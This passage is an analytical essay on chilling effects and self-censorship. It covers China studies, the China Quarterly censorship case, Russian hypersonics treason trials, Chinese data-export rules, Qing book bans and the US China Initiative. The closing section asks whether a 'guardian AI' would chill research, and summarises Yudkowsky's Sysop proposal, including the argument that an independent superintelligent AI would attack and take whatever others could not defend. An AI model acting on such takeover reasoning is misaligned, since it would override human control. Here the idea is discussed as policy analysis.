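The Japanese figures do not show that caution declined after 2018, or that scholars in Japan are braver. The two groups work in different fields, and Ito and colleagues changed the wording of some questions. The results also depend on how non-respondents would have answered. If none of them had ever dropped a project, the share among everyone invited would be about 4 per cent in 2018 and 7 per cent in Japan, reversing the order.

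The most common precaution in Japan, which the table omits, was to avoid naming Chinese collaborators or sources in a publication. 24.9 per cent of respondents had done this. It protects people in China, and readers may lose very little, although other researchers will find it harder to check the work.

Disciplines differed greatly. Scholars of politics, law, sociology and anthropology had met the most pressure and changed their work the most, while those in literature and philosophy were affected least. Historians were in between, and 26.2 per cent had experienced censorship. Ito and colleagues think Japan's long tradition of studying classical texts gives its scholars some protection. They doubt the protection will last, because the Party is taking more interest in ancient history and classical thought.

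Economics and business are exceptions. The Chinese authorities had told only 8.3 per cent of scholars in these fields that their work was sensitive, but had put direct pressure, such as interrogation or detention, on 13.9 per cent. Ito and colleagues attribute this to a Japanese tradition of economic research that relies on local interviews. An economist who waited for an official warning before taking care could therefore have faced direct pressure first.

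Between 2013 and 2024, several scholars with posts in Japan were detained or disappeared during visits to China. About 32 per cent of respondents said these cases had influenced their choice of topics at least somewhat, although only 3 per cent had experienced physical threats or detention themselves. The question named the detentions as a possible influence, which may have led some to agree. Still, the gap is what one would expect if a few frightening cases affect many people who only hear about them.

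Respondents who had met obstacles were especially likely to take precautions. Ito and colleagues suggest that they may have learned from the experience, but scholars with riskier projects would probably meet more obstacles and take more precautions anyway. Despite the pressure, about 35 per cent of respondents had visited the mainland for research since January 2020.

### Advice to students

Among respondents who supervised graduate students, 43.2 per cent had asked students to consider the political sensitivity of a topic or encouraged them to reconsider one. The share was 58.3 per cent in sociology and anthropology and 55.6 per cent in politics and law. It was lower in philosophy (38.9 per cent), history (34.7 per cent) and literature (24.1 per cent), but even the literature figure is high for a field where scholars seldom face direct interference.

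The number of supervisors who had given such advice was four times the number of respondents who had dropped a project of their own. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because advising a student to consider the risk is a much milder step than abandoning research. But supervisors have reasons to be more careful for a student than for themselves, since a student who loses access halfway through a dissertation may have no career, while a professor with a permanent post can continue working after losing a visa. Some supervisors in Japan also changed their advice according to whether a Chinese student planned to go home.

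Ito and colleagues describe the result as a "generational filter". Older scholars can draw on contacts and material they collected when China was more open, but they steer their students towards safer subjects. If those students become supervisors, fewer people will be able to teach the riskier ones.

### Scholars inside China

Greitens and Truex left mainland scholars out of their survey because the subject was sensitive, and Truex notes that these scholars face much heavier barriers. Even ordinary teaching can be risky. In *‘It Is Especially Scary to See Students’*, Jiang interviewed 10 professors in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau about students who inform on their teachers. Jiang concludes that professors who escape the informants, through luck or obedience, may come to look down on colleagues who challenge the official line. A cautious professor may therefore worry about her colleagues'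 opinion as well as the Party's.

Researchers can study mainland scholars through their published work, without asking them about their fears. The political scientists Ning Leng and Elizabeth Plantan combined this approach with in-depth interviews. They hand-coded and analysed more than 5,000 publications from 1985 to 2022 by scholars at American and Chinese universities, according to idw's *Disappearing Research* (2025), an announcement of a talk by Leng. Ito and colleagues cite the study as evidence that Party oversight, cautious publishers and signals from colleagues have led mainland scholars to censor themselves.

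The comparison with American universities is useful because topics also go out of fashion. If scholars in China stop writing about village elections while those in the United States continue, politics is a likelier cause than running out of things to say. But a list of publications cannot show whether a Chinese scholar never wrote an article or wrote one that no editor would print. Leng and Plantan's interviews can help distinguish self-censorship from censorship by editors, at least for the scholars who agreed to talk.

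Ma (2022), in *How Does an Authoritarian State Co-opt Its Social Scientists Studying Civil Society?*, examined 12,640 articles on civil society that Chinese journals published between 1998 and 2018. Civil society is roughly the voluntary groups that people form outside the state. The share of articles using the exact Chinese term for "civil society", which the Party regards with suspicion, fell from 10.7 per cent in 2009 to 1 per cent in 2018.

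Some of these scholars had probably just changed their vocabulary, like the foreign researchers who described their projects differently. The government prefers phrases such as "social governance", and a scholar can study a charity under either name. But the number of articles on the whole subject also fell, from 906 in 2015 to 679 in 2018, so the change went beyond wording. The counts do not show how much of the decline was self-censorship, since editors may have removed the term or rejected the articles.

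Ma also used a computer program that compares the meanings of words to measure how closely each article resembled the government's current Five-Year Plan, which sets out its main policies. Ma followed the same scholars over time and found that they wrote more like the plan when they were closer to the centre of the co-author network, with fewer steps separating them from everyone else. They wrote less like it when they connected groups that otherwise had little contact. Ma suggests that such go-betweens meet more varied ideas and have more freedom to pursue them.

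Scholars with grants wrote more like the plan than scholars without them, but a given scholar's articles were no closer to the plan in years with funding than in years without. This seems to count against Elizabeth Perry's view that research grants help to keep Chinese academics compliant. However, a scholar who hopes for a grant has a reason to write in the government's language before she gets it, and if she does so every year, her funded and unfunded work will look alike. Ma suggests that grants have their effect through universities, whose promotion systems may have selected compliant scholars long before they could apply for the largest grants.

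Similarity to a plan also doesn't prove that scholars were obeying it. Articles from 2006 to 2010 resembled the next Five-Year Plan more than the one in force, which Ma takes as a sign that the government adopted some of the scholars' ideas. Influence appears to have gone both ways, at least in those years.

### *The China Quarterly* and its publisher

Scholars also depend on publishers, who have business in China to protect. On 18 August 2017 Cambridge University Press announced that it had blocked more than 300 articles and reviews from *The China Quarterly* on its website in China. The Chinese authorities had asked it to, and the publisher feared that they would otherwise block the entire site. After an outcry and threats of a boycott, it restored all the material within days.

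The directive that the publisher had obeyed was unusually informative because it came with a list of 304 items. Wong and Kwong (2019), in *Academic Censorship in China*, compared these with articles on the same themes that the censors had left alone. More than half of the 304 were book reviews. Over 40 per cent of all the items concerned Mao Zedong or the Cultural Revolution, the violent campaign that Mao launched in 1966, and about 15 per cent concerned Tiananmen.

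Wong and Kwong concluded that the censors had mostly searched titles and abstracts for keywords and had not read the articles. The list included only one article from a series about the former leader Deng Xiaoping, "Deng Xiaoping: The Statesman", whose abstract mentions Tiananmen. It also included an article on the legal system that merely referred to the ten years since Tiananmen, but omitted one that called the massacre the "June Fourth Incident". But someone must have checked some of the results, because the list also omitted an article about parades in Tiananmen Square in the 1950s.

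Praising the government did little to protect an article. The list included articles on the central government's investment in Tibet, perhaps because they also mentioned the 2008 protests there. A scholar would have gained nothing by softening her conclusions to stay out of trouble, but might have kept her Chinese readers by leaving a single word out of her abstract. The censors were less predictable about Taiwan, listing some articles but sparing others that described the island as independent in practice.

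The list shows only what officials wanted to keep from readers in China, not which authors they would have punished. Officials might still give a visa to an author on the list, or refuse one to an author who was not on it. Wong and Kwong also suspect that the censors kept the list short to test how the publisher and foreign scholars would react.

The outcome is some evidence that Cambridge overestimated the danger of refusing. When Wong and Kwong checked informally a year later, in August 2018, readers in China could still open both the listed and unlisted articles. But Cambridge had some reason to take the threat seriously, because China had shut down LexisNexis, an American database service, in March 2017 after it refused to remove some of its content. Nobody there could have known how China would respond to a refusal from Cambridge.

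Springer Nature, a larger publisher, made the opposite choice and blocked access in China to more than 1,000 articles containing terms such as "Tibet" and "Taiwan". According to Times Higher Education's *How can scholars tackle the rise of Chinese censorship in the West?*, the company denied that this was censorship and said it was following China's "regulatory requirements". Cooper's *Conditions of Academic Journal Censorship Complicity and Resistance in China*, which draws on interviews with 12 academics and 12 people in publishing, describes Western publishers as having to choose between restricting sensitive content and risking the loss of the Chinese market.

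### Timidity or care for others?

The year after the Cambridge affair, critics accused China scholars of censoring themselves. In September 2018 the journalist Isaac Stone Fish declared "an epidemic of self-censorship" about China at American universities, a phrase quoted in *Academic Freedom and China*, from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). That month a *Washington Post* editorial argued that leading experts often kept silent about repression because they feared for their visas, their standing with university administrators or their Chinese colleagues. The National Committee on United States–China Relations (NCUSCR) responded by asking "Where is the evidence?" and pointed to the survey by Greitens and Truex, both fellows in one of its programmes.

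Dunning (2026), in *The UK's China researchers need more courage*, accepts that access to China is important but argues that understanding the country requires more research on subjects the Party finds contentious. Dunning begins with Anne-Marie Brady, an expert on the Party at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. In about a year, she had two break-ins at her office and a burglary at home, Chinese security agents questioned her friends, and a mechanic told her that someone had tampered with her tyres. Her example might encourage readers to show similar courage, or it might deter them from studying the Party.

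Many of the scholars in the 2018 survey defended restraint on ethical grounds. A foreign professor who angers the authorities may lose her visa, but the farmer or official who spoke to her may lose far more and cannot leave the country. These respondents thought a researcher's first duty was to such people, and some objected to calling their restraint self-censorship. One had stopped trying to do fieldwork in Xinjiang because it could put informants at risk, and wondered whether that counted as self-censorship.

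Scholars who stay silent to protect informants or colleagues are still censoring themselves, even though the punishment would fall on someone else. Calling this self-censorship doesn't make it less justified, since university ethics boards expect researchers everywhere to withhold a source's name or cancel a dangerous interview. But readers lose the same knowledge whether scholars are protecting themselves or their informants, and officials who want less research on Xinjiang benefit either way. When officials send warnings through Chinese colleagues, they use scholars' concern for others.

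The defence that scholars are protecting their informants applies to interviews and fieldwork, but much less to research that uses satellite images, published statistics or documents already outside China. Scholars who avoid a subject only to protect informants should still be willing to study it from such sources, so if they avoid it altogether, fear for their own access becomes a more likely explanation. Some respondents thought that scholars had become more adventurous because they could now collect and analyse texts from the internet without anyone's permission. Greitens and Truex did not measure how often this happened.

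Respondents also distinguished between research and public comment. They agreed that it was wrong to change findings to please the Party, but not on whether it was wrong to publish findings in a journal and decline to write a critical newspaper article. Some attributed that silence to fear of losing access, while others considered writing for newspapers a personal choice and not part of a scholar's job. The *Washington Post* mainly criticized silence in public debate, while many scholars were defending their research, so both sides could be partly right.

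Another reply to the critics is that politics matters less than ordinary academic pressures. Asked what affected their research and publications, 41 per cent of respondents rated tenure and promotion as very important, 35 per cent funding, and 20 per cent political pressure from China. But one in five is still a large share, and the categories overlap. A young scholar may avoid a sensitive topic because she needs a visa to finish the book she needs for tenure, and she could truthfully describe this as career pressure.

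A dispute over a planned special issue of *The China Quarterly* shows how hard it is to agree even on a single case. Siu reports in *What's the 'dirty secret' of Western academics who self-censor work on China?* that the Australian scholar James Leibold had spent two years on a paper for the issue, which argued that state surveillance in Xinjiang conflicted with the aims of China's Belt and Road trade initiative. Leibold, Matthew Erie and Agnieszka Joniak-Lüthi later explained their different positions together in ASAA's *Censorship and Sinology in the Era of Chinese Neo-Authoritarianism*. They agreed that scholars owe a duty of care first to their participants and collaborators in China and only then to themselves. They also thought it foolish to hold all scholars to one standard, since their circumstances differ so much.

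British scholars are divided too. Times Higher Education's *China’s campus repression being ‘partially replicated’ in UK* (2025) describes a survey of 50 of them by UK-China Transparency, a group that calls for more openness about universities' foreign partnerships. Thirty-eight per cent felt that concerns about relations with China had made original investigative research harder, and 46 per cent did not. Nearly two-thirds believed that universities' need for Chinese students' fees affected how administrators weighed relations with China. Reliance on fees is a separate source of pressure from the Chinese police, and could affect scholars who have no plans to visit China. But the survey was small, with each respondent accounting for two percentage points, and scholars with complaints may have been more willing to take part.

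### Projects that nobody started

One respondent in the 2018 survey pointed out that plenty of published work on China is very critical, but that nobody can know how many pieces scholars "never submitted for review". Greitens and Truex could ask people whether they had decided against a project, but someone who has avoided Tibet for 20 years may never have had a project to decide against. If she has stopped thinking about the subject, as Link's idea of "fossilized fear" suggests can happen, she can honestly answer that she does not censor herself.

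Surveys of China scholars also miss people who avoided the field or left it early. Some students choose another country because they have heard that China is difficult to study, and others start a doctorate on China and leave. Neither group is likely to be on survey mailing lists. The field could look bolder in surveys over time because more cautious people had left or never joined, even as it produced less work on sensitive subjects.

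It is not clear whether scholars who respond are more cautious than those who don't. Ito and colleagues worry that scholars who have suffered repression are more eager to respond, which would make repression seem more common than it is. But the most frightened scholars may not respond at all.

Universities could supply some of the missing evidence. Many doctoral students submit a proposal and an ethics application before they begin their research. A university could compare early proposals with finished dissertations, both for students who study China and for those who study less restrictive countries, to see whether sensitive topics disappeared more often in the first group. This comparison would still miss the ideas that students gave up before they wrote anything down.

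## Caution in natural science and business

An engineer who studies how air flows over a metal surface has less reason to expect police attention than a scholar who writes about Tibet, a subject the Chinese government is known to care about. If vague prohibitions make engineers and companies hold back as well, a country loses more than knowledge about politics. Few technical subjects are entirely safe, though, because many have military uses. The physicists in the best-documented recent case worked on the science behind some of the Russian government's most prized weapons.

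### Aerodynamics in Novosibirsk

Hypersonic missiles travel at more than five times the speed of sound and can change direction on the way. Since 2015 the FSB, Russia's security service, has arrested a series of physicists who study flight at such speeds or work at institutes that do, and accused them of treason. T-invariant's *The Old to Prison, the Young to the Exit*, an overview from a publication about Russian science, counts 11 of them, three of whom have died. Four were regular co-authors, and all but Galkin worked at the Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics in Novosibirsk:

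| Scientist | Arrested | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Anatoly Maslov, chief researcher | June 2022 | 14 years (May 2024) |
| Alexander Shiplyuk, director | August 2022 | 15 years (September 2024) |
| Valery Zvegintsev, founder of a laboratory | April 2023 | 12.5 years (May 2026) |
| Vladislav Galkin, Tomsk Polytechnic University | 2023 | 12.5 years (May 2026) |

Russian courts try treason cases behind closed doors, so outsiders know about the charges only from leaks. The Moscow Times' *Novosibirsk Court Jails 2 Hypersonic Researchers for Treason* (2026) reports that, according to the state news agency TASS, the case against Zvegintsev and Galkin stemmed from an article in an Iranian journal. The article was about air intakes for high-speed aircraft, according to BBC's *'Spy mania'*. A source at the Russian Academy of Sciences, quoted in Meduza's *Open letter reveals fourth Novosibirsk scientist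 hit with treason charges* (2023), said that two expert reviews had checked the article for classified information.

Other defendants reportedly had official approval too. Valery Golubkin, a physicist at an aerodynamics institute near Moscow, was sentenced to 12 years over an international project. In T-invariant's *Hypersonic Horror Continues* (2024), the lawyer Ivan Pavlov says that government agencies had approved the project and that Golubkin had written conclusions that his documents contained no state secrets. The family of Dmitry Kolker, a laser physicist who died days after his arrest in 2022, told the BBC that he was charged over lectures he had given in China, and that the FSB had approved their content and sent an agent with him.

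IStories' *We Will Imprison This One and Buy That One*, an article by a Russian investigative outlet, describes how investigators get around such approvals. They press the people who signed a clearance to say that they never read the material or that someone talked them into signing. Then they choose new experts, usually military engineers, who can classify even textbook information. Vladimir Lapygin, the first of the 11 to be arrested, tried to explain to an investigator that an ellipse is not secret just because a missile's nose is elliptical.

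These accounts come from colleagues, relatives and defence lawyers, and the evidence against the scientists is secret. A retired FSB general, Alexander Mikhailov, told the BBC that there must be "substantial grounds" for such heavy sentences. T-invariant itself thinks that the security services had evidence of a real leak of information about hypersonics. Some of the verdicts may therefore be right. But other physicists cannot learn what to avoid, even from a correct verdict, if the court never says what the secret was.

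In May 2023, after Zvegintsev's arrest, the institute's staff published an open letter, which later disappeared from its website. "We simply do not understand how to continue doing our job," they wrote. Any paper or talk could lead to a treason charge, but the state judged their work mainly by how widely they presented it in papers and at conferences. A physicist who stopped publishing to be safer from the FSB would therefore fail at the job. The staff's position was much like that of the Confucius Institute teachers who could get into trouble either by arguing or by staying silent.

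A group of young researchers from Novosibirsk then tried to find out where the limits were. The Academy's Siberian branch helped arrange a meeting with the regional FSB, where the researchers asked how they could work safely. T-invariant heard that the answer was something like "Just work well and don't do anything bad."

Olga Orlova, T-invariant's editor-in-chief, thinks officials give this kind of answer to keep people guessing. She told IStories that if the persecution followed any clear idea, scientists would adjust to it and stop being afraid. But the officers may have had no limit to disclose. Yevgeny Smirnov, a lawyer who has defended scientists in such cases, told the BBC that FSB officers had privately admitted to him that they opened hypersonics cases "to satisfy the wishes of those higher up". If officers choose defendants to please their superiors, a physicist's caution about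 particular topics matters less than whether the FSB needs another case.

### Did the physicists change their work?

The evidence is mostly anecdotal. After Maslov's arrest in 2022, the institute's staff warned of "an unprecedented outflow of young scientists" and falling motivation in a letter quoted in JURIST's *Scientist in Russia hypersonic missile program jailed, accused of treason* (2022). In the 2023 letter, they wrote that the best students were refusing to join them. A source at the institute told T-invariant that three young colleagues had left after the arrests, and that the true number was probably far higher. Shiplyuk's son, who had started his career there, moved to IT.

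Zvegintsev and Shiplyuk kept publishing papers after their arrests. Zvegintsev's name also appeared on a 2025 patent for a grenade-launcher munition designed to destroy drones.

It makes some sense that young researchers would leave while older ones carried on. Treason has no statute of limitations in Russia, and several of the cases apparently go back to European projects that ended about a decade ago. A physicist who worked on one of them would not remove that risk by changing fields now. Andrey Tsaturyan, a Russian scientist, told T-invariant that for this reason he was not sure there was any point in running away from hypersonics. A graduate student with no publications can still avoid the danger by staying out of the field. If so, the arrests would mainly reduce the supply of new researchers, and the effect might not appear in publication counts for years.

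Younger researchers are also at risk. In June 2026 the authorities arrested Maxim Kravchuk, a 35-year-old aerodynamics specialist at the Russian space agency's main research institute. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Judge Orders Detention of Space Researcher on Treason Allegations* (2026) could report almost nothing about the case beyond his two trips each to Ukraine and Moldova between 2016 and 2019. His colleagues have to guess whether the trips, his research or something else led to the arrest.

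Another problem with counting papers is that sanctions and isolation have also made it harder for Russian scientists to get equipment and publish abroad, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Scientists in Russia* points out. To separate out the effect of the arrests, researchers could compare the number of papers on hypersonic flow with the number in a branch of Russian physics that faces the same sanctions but has had no arrests. If the number of hypersonics papers fell much further, fear would be a likely cause, although some authors might have moved to classified work.

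Re: Russia's *Velvet Terror* cites a database of wartime repression that puts the number of scholars in prison at no more than 30. One researcher who studies the subject told IStories that this is enough to intimidate scientists but not to destroy science. But hypersonics is a small field, and the FSB arrested three leading researchers from a single institute in less than a year. The institute's staff warned that the cases could set back Russia's progress in hypersonic technology, according to The Moscow Times' *3 Russian Hypersonic Missile Scientists Jailed for Treason, Colleagues Say* (2023).

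### Asking permission

Russia has since added a formal approval system. Meduza's *Putin signs law giving FSB oversight of Russia's scientific collaboration abroad* (2025) describes the law that introduced it, whose drafters said it would not affect the "freedom of scientific creativity". Under rules that began to take effect in spring 2026, civilian scientists need the FSB's agreement for research with foreign partners, but only in fields on an official list. That list did not yet exist in December 2025, when Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2025) advised clients on the rules in *Scientific Activities Involving Foreign Counterparties Will Be Subject to Coordination*.

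Requiring scientists to get permission first could in principle reduce self-censorship, because those with a permit would no longer have to guess what is allowed. The science ministry may have intended this, since one view in the IStories article is that it was trying to make dealings with the FSB "at least somewhat predictable". But a permit helps only if investigators respect it later, and Kolker's family says the FSB's approval did not protect him.

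The authorities have up to 70 days to answer each request for permission to work with foreigners, and a scientist who is refused has to start again, according to Russian Life's *Research under Surveillance* (2025). The astrophysicist Sergei Popov expects that scientists will increasingly avoid foreigners to escape the procedure. This would have the same effect on a joint project as fear of punishment, even if the motive is not exactly fear. The lawyer Valeria Vetoshkina warns that anyone who works with foreigners without a permit will be in more danger than before.

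Some institutions have required more checks than a secrecy law would seem to need. *Expanded Russian secrecy law tightens researchers’ freedom to publish* (Guinnessy, 2015) reports that in 2015, after Russia expanded its secrecy law, a biology institute at Moscow State University ordered its scientists to send all their papers to the FSB before submitting them to journals. Other institutions were issuing similar orders. An administrator who sends everything does not have to decide which papers are sensitive, but the scientists have to wait longer to publish.

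### Data and espionage in China

Companies in China have faced a similar question about which information they may send abroad. The Data Security Law of 2021 gave special protection to "important data" and left government departments and regions to draw up catalogues of what counted. From September 2022, companies needed a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration to export important data. The rules defined the term only by the harm its misuse might do, for example to national security, the economy or social stability. Most industries still had no catalogue, so a carmaker or drug company had to judge for itself whether its customer or factory data was important.

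The anti-espionage law became broader at about the same time. Since July 2023 it has covered state secrets, intelligence, and other documents and data "related to national security and interests", but it does not define those interests. In March 2023, before the legislature passed the amendment, the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for investors, and detained five of its local staff. In April they questioned employees of the consultancy Bain in Shanghai, and in May they announced raids on Capvision, which connects clients with industry experts.

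These firms sell information that helps foreigners decide whether to invest, and much of it is ordinary business research. Other companies that held such information limited foreigners' access to it. From April 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, stopped giving many foreign subscribers access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks, and told them it was following the data-export rules. The financial data company Wind also restricted what some overseas clients could see.

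Some of CNKI's cuts may have followed direct instructions. Regulators opened a cybersecurity review of the company in 2022 and may have told it privately what they wanted. If they did not, the cuts look like over-compliance, since published theses are not secret. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right from a missing yearbook alone.

In March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration moved the burden of uncertainty away from companies, an unusual step for a Chinese regulator. Its new rules let a company treat data as unimportant when exporting it, unless the authorities have told the company or publicly announced that the data is important. The rules also exempted many routine transfers, such as those needed to book a hotel or manage staff, and exports of non-sensitive personal information about fewer than 100,000 people in a year.

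Suppose a company has 100 files and cannot tell which two are important. Under the old rules, it had to submit all 100 for assessment, keep them all in China, or risk exporting some without assessment. Under the new rules, it can export any file that nobody has named as important. This is similar to the binding list of permitted topics that would test whether fear was holding academics back, except that the state lists what is forbidden and allows everything else.

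The change reduced what companies had to do. It is harder to tell whether they then sent abroad the data they had been holding back. A drop in applications for security assessments could mean that companies trusted the new rules enough to stop applying, or that they had already moved their data to servers in China and no longer needed to export it. The best evidence would be a company restoring a service it had cut, such as a database reopening its yearbooks to foreign readers.

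The rules also did not change the anti-espionage law, which the Ministry of State Security enforces. A consultancy can satisfy the Cyberspace Administration and still have to worry about the ministry. The 2024 rules therefore probably helped a hotel chain that sends bookings to its head office much more than they helped a firm that interviews experts about Chinese chipmakers.

### The Qing book bans

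The aerodynamics and data-export cases are too recent to show whether caution does lasting damage. The best evidence on that question comes from the 18th century. Between 1772 and 1783 the Qianlong Emperor of the Qing dynasty had scholars compile the *Siku Quanshu*, or Complete Library in Four Sections, the largest collection of books in Chinese history. Officials gathered more than 13,000 titles from across the empire. They approved about 10,000 and banned about 3,100, many of which touched on the dynasty's right to rule.

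*Knowledge Suppression and Resilience under Censorship* (Bai, Jia and Yang, 2024) examines what happened to Chinese publishing afterwards. The campaign resembled a modern vague prohibition. People knew roughly which subjects were risky, but local officials, whose promotion could depend on how many books they confiscated, often searched beyond the official list. Neighbours denounced one another. Most owners of banned books lost only the books. But in about 100 cases during the emperor's reign, the state prosecuted people for what they had written or printed, and it sometimes executed the author, the publisher and members of their families.

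The researchers collected records of 161,007 titles published between 1662 and 1949. Chinese bibliographers had long sorted books into about 50 fixed categories, such as medicine and military strategy. For each category, Bai and colleagues measured censorship as

banned titles / (banned titles + titles approved for the Complete Library)

The average censorship rate across categories was 12 per cent, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the categories differed) of 16 percentage points. Chronicle history and military strategy were among the most heavily censored categories, and medicine was among the least.

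Bai and colleagues then compared how publishing changed in categories with more and less censorship. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all categories equally, such as a war or a fall in the price of paper. It relies on the categories having followed similar trends before the bans, and the researchers found no sign that they had been diverging.

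From 1773 to 1839, one standard deviation more censorship reduced the number of titles a category published by 15 to 18 per cent relative to other categories. Suppose two categories each published 100 titles a year before the bans, and 12 per cent of books were banned in the first and 28 per cent in the second. If the first stayed at 100, the second would have fallen to about 82. Because the method compares categories, it cannot detect caution that spread evenly across all subjects.

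The gap closed after the 1840s, when war with Britain and a civil war weakened the state. The revival was strongest in ports forced open by foreign powers and elsewhere along the coast and the Yangtze, where government control slipped first. In the rest of the country, publishing in heavily censored categories stayed low until the dynasty fell in 1911. This pattern suggests that publishers had been responding to a continuing threat rather than to a loss of interest.

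### Banned, lost or never written?

A fall in the number of titles could have at least three causes. Officials banned some books outright. Authors may also have written less because they could no longer consult the banned works, and authors and publishers may have avoided whole subjects out of fear.

Direct bans explain little of the fall in the number of titles in heavily censored categories. Words typical of banned books' titles made up only 2.3 per cent of the keywords in all titles. Bai and colleagues also used a computer program to score how closely each title resembled the banned ones. The roughly 85 per cent of titles that were least similar also declined in number in the heavily censored categories and accounted for most of the total loss.

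To test the second cause, a shortage of source material, they compared categories that had permanently lost more of their banned books with those whose banned books had survived. Of the banned books, 1,319 have disappeared and 1,783 survive. If authors had lacked source material, the categories with greater losses should have taken longer to recover, or never recovered. Instead, both groups followed much the same path.

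This leaves fear as the most likely explanation, and the study tests whether it affected publishers, authors or both. Authors who died before 1773 could not react to the bans, so any change in how often their books appeared must be due to publishers (or readers). Publishers did print fewer of their works in the heavily censored categories. To test for fear among authors, the researchers looked at books that came out after 1840, when the danger had largely passed. Works by people who had lived under the bans were still scarce in those categories, but works by people who had died before the bans were not. The first group had apparently written less on risky subjects, although they might have written manuscripts that nobody kept.

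The loss of publishers seems to have been the main reason for the fall in titles. Categories with one standard deviation more censorship had 22 per cent fewer publishers, a drop large enough to account for the fall. Most of this drop came from publishers going out of business or never entering the field, rather than from established ones switching subjects. Authors willing to take a risk might therefore have found no one to print their books.

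The data still do not fully separate banning from self-censorship. If an official seized an unlisted book, its disappearance appears in the data as a chilling effect, although it was censorship. Historians also suspect that the surviving lists of banned books are incomplete. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully distinguish publishers' caution from that of readers, who may have been afraid to own such books.

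A less serious worry is that the records include only books that survived. Frightened owners may have burned books in the risky categories, which would make it look as if publishers had printed fewer. But they would presumably have burned older books too, which would also lower the figures for the years before the bans and make the decline look smaller.

Natural science made up only about 11 per cent of titles, but Bai and colleagues found a similar decline and recovery in categories that included science. A scientific category suffered if officials had banned many of its books, and they banned very few medical ones. These findings do not mean that Chinese science as a whole shrank.

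The recovery was also incomplete. Publishing in the restricted categories returned to its earlier trend, but there is no firm evidence that it rose above that trend to make up for the lost books. A category that lost 18 per cent of each year's books for 67 years would have lost about 12 years' worth. Some of the words typical of banned titles remained rare until 1911. Bai and colleagues suggest that the suppression probably contributed to China's intellectual stagnation while Europe was industrialising, which is plausible but goes well beyond what a count of titles can show.

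### The China Initiative

All these cases involve authoritarian states, so it is hard to tell whether people held back because of the regime or because unclear rules carried heavy penalties. The United States offers a useful comparison. In 2018 its Department of Justice launched the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage. Many of the academics it pursued, mostly scientists of Chinese origin, were accused of failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions on federal grant applications, rather than of spying.

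*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 150 academics were under open investigation and two dozen had been charged with crimes. The best known was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group broke up. A year later, prosecutors dropped all the charges.

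Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research. Of those who had received federal grants, 45 per cent now wanted to avoid applying for more. Sixty-one per cent had thought about leaving the country.

Scientists who avoid grants are keeping a safety margin, as Jaguar Logistics did when it refused to serve certain bookshops. Applying for a federal grant is legal, and so is working with a Chinese colleague if the applicant declares it. But an omission in the application can be a crime, and a scientist can avoid that risk by not applying. Among the 445 respondents who intended to avoid grants, 84 per cent feared legal liability for errors in forms and disclosures, and 66 per cent worried that their Chinese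 collaborations would put them under suspicion.

These answers probably overstate the effect. The researchers could not draw a random sample because they had no list of all such scientists, and they warn that people with grievances may have been more likely to respond and to exaggerate. They ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, an organisation set up in response to Chen's arrest. It is also easier to say that one would rather avoid grants than to give them up, especially for scientists who need them to run a laboratory.

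According to SCCEI, a Stanford University centre that studies the Chinese economy, departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 per cent after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. But departures had already been rising for years, partly because China offered money and prestige.

In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign support as part of a set of investigations. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compares the output of 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with that of 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries. After 2018 the first group's publications fell by about 2 per cent relative to the second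 group's, and citations to their new papers fell by about 10 per cent.

By July 2021, universities had disclosed investigations of at least 214 scientists, equal to only 0.6 per cent of the first group and too few to explain the fall in citations by themselves. The fall was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and on work with China, and it began in 2019, before the pandemic. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists and heard about three causes: lost funding, fewer students and collaborators from China, and reluctance to start new projects with Chinese partners. Only the last is self-censorship, and Jia and colleagues could not determine its share of the fall. That share may grow, because a project not started in 2019 would have produced papers only some years later.

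### The regime or the rules?

The American evidence shows that people with no political message can hold back even in a democracy with independent courts. It is less clear that vague rules caused this. A scientist may understand a disclosure form and still fear forgetting one unpaid lectureship among dozens of entries. If a small slip can end a career, a clear rule that is easy to break by accident will deter people about as much as a vague one.

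Hostility also played a part. When Xie and colleagues asked why people felt unsafe, 65 per cent mentioned anti-Asian hate and violence, almost as many as the 67 per cent who mentioned government investigations. Respondents who had been insulted outside work were more likely to consider leaving. Fear of conducting research still predicted avoidance of grants after the researchers controlled for personal and professional differences, but the effects of investigations and hostility are hard to separate in a single survey because both rose in the same years.

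The type of government probably affects whether scientists protest and what their protests achieve. American scientists founded an organisation, ran surveys and criticised the programme in public. The Department of Justice dropped the programme's name in early 2022, although Xie and colleagues note that much of the work continued. In Russia, the Novosibirsk institute's letter was a rare protest. The other institutes where the FSB arrested physicists have not commented, according to the BBC. Scientists who can complain may get a rule clarified or a prosecution dropped, and their colleagues learn from the result.

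According to *Pandora's Box*, NIH director Monica Bertagnolli has since acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers, and promised guidelines and other steps to repair relations. The head of the Asian American Scholar Forum replied that written, specific policies help increase transparency. If uncertainty about the forms kept scientists away from federal grants, clear guidelines should bring many of them back, including people who still feel unwelcome in the country. If they understand the forms and still stay away, the more likely cause is the size of the penalty or the hostility they face.

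## Would a guardian AI have the same effect?

Scientists in Russia and the United States avoided lawful work because they could be imprisoned or lose their careers over a mistake. A guardian AI, which would prevent a few catastrophes and otherwise leave people alone, might never punish anyone. People could still avoid research it would allow, depending on what it forbids and how it enforces the limit. Proposals for such systems differ considerably on both points.

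### What the proposals would forbid

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) described a "Sysop" (short for system operator), a superintelligent AI that would run underneath everything else in the Solar System, as an operating system runs underneath a computer's programs. He thought the world would probably need one. He argued that if many superintelligent AIs existed independently, one would eventually attack and take everything the others could not defend. And if defences became perfect, nobody could rescue people from a closed community whose rulers tortured them.

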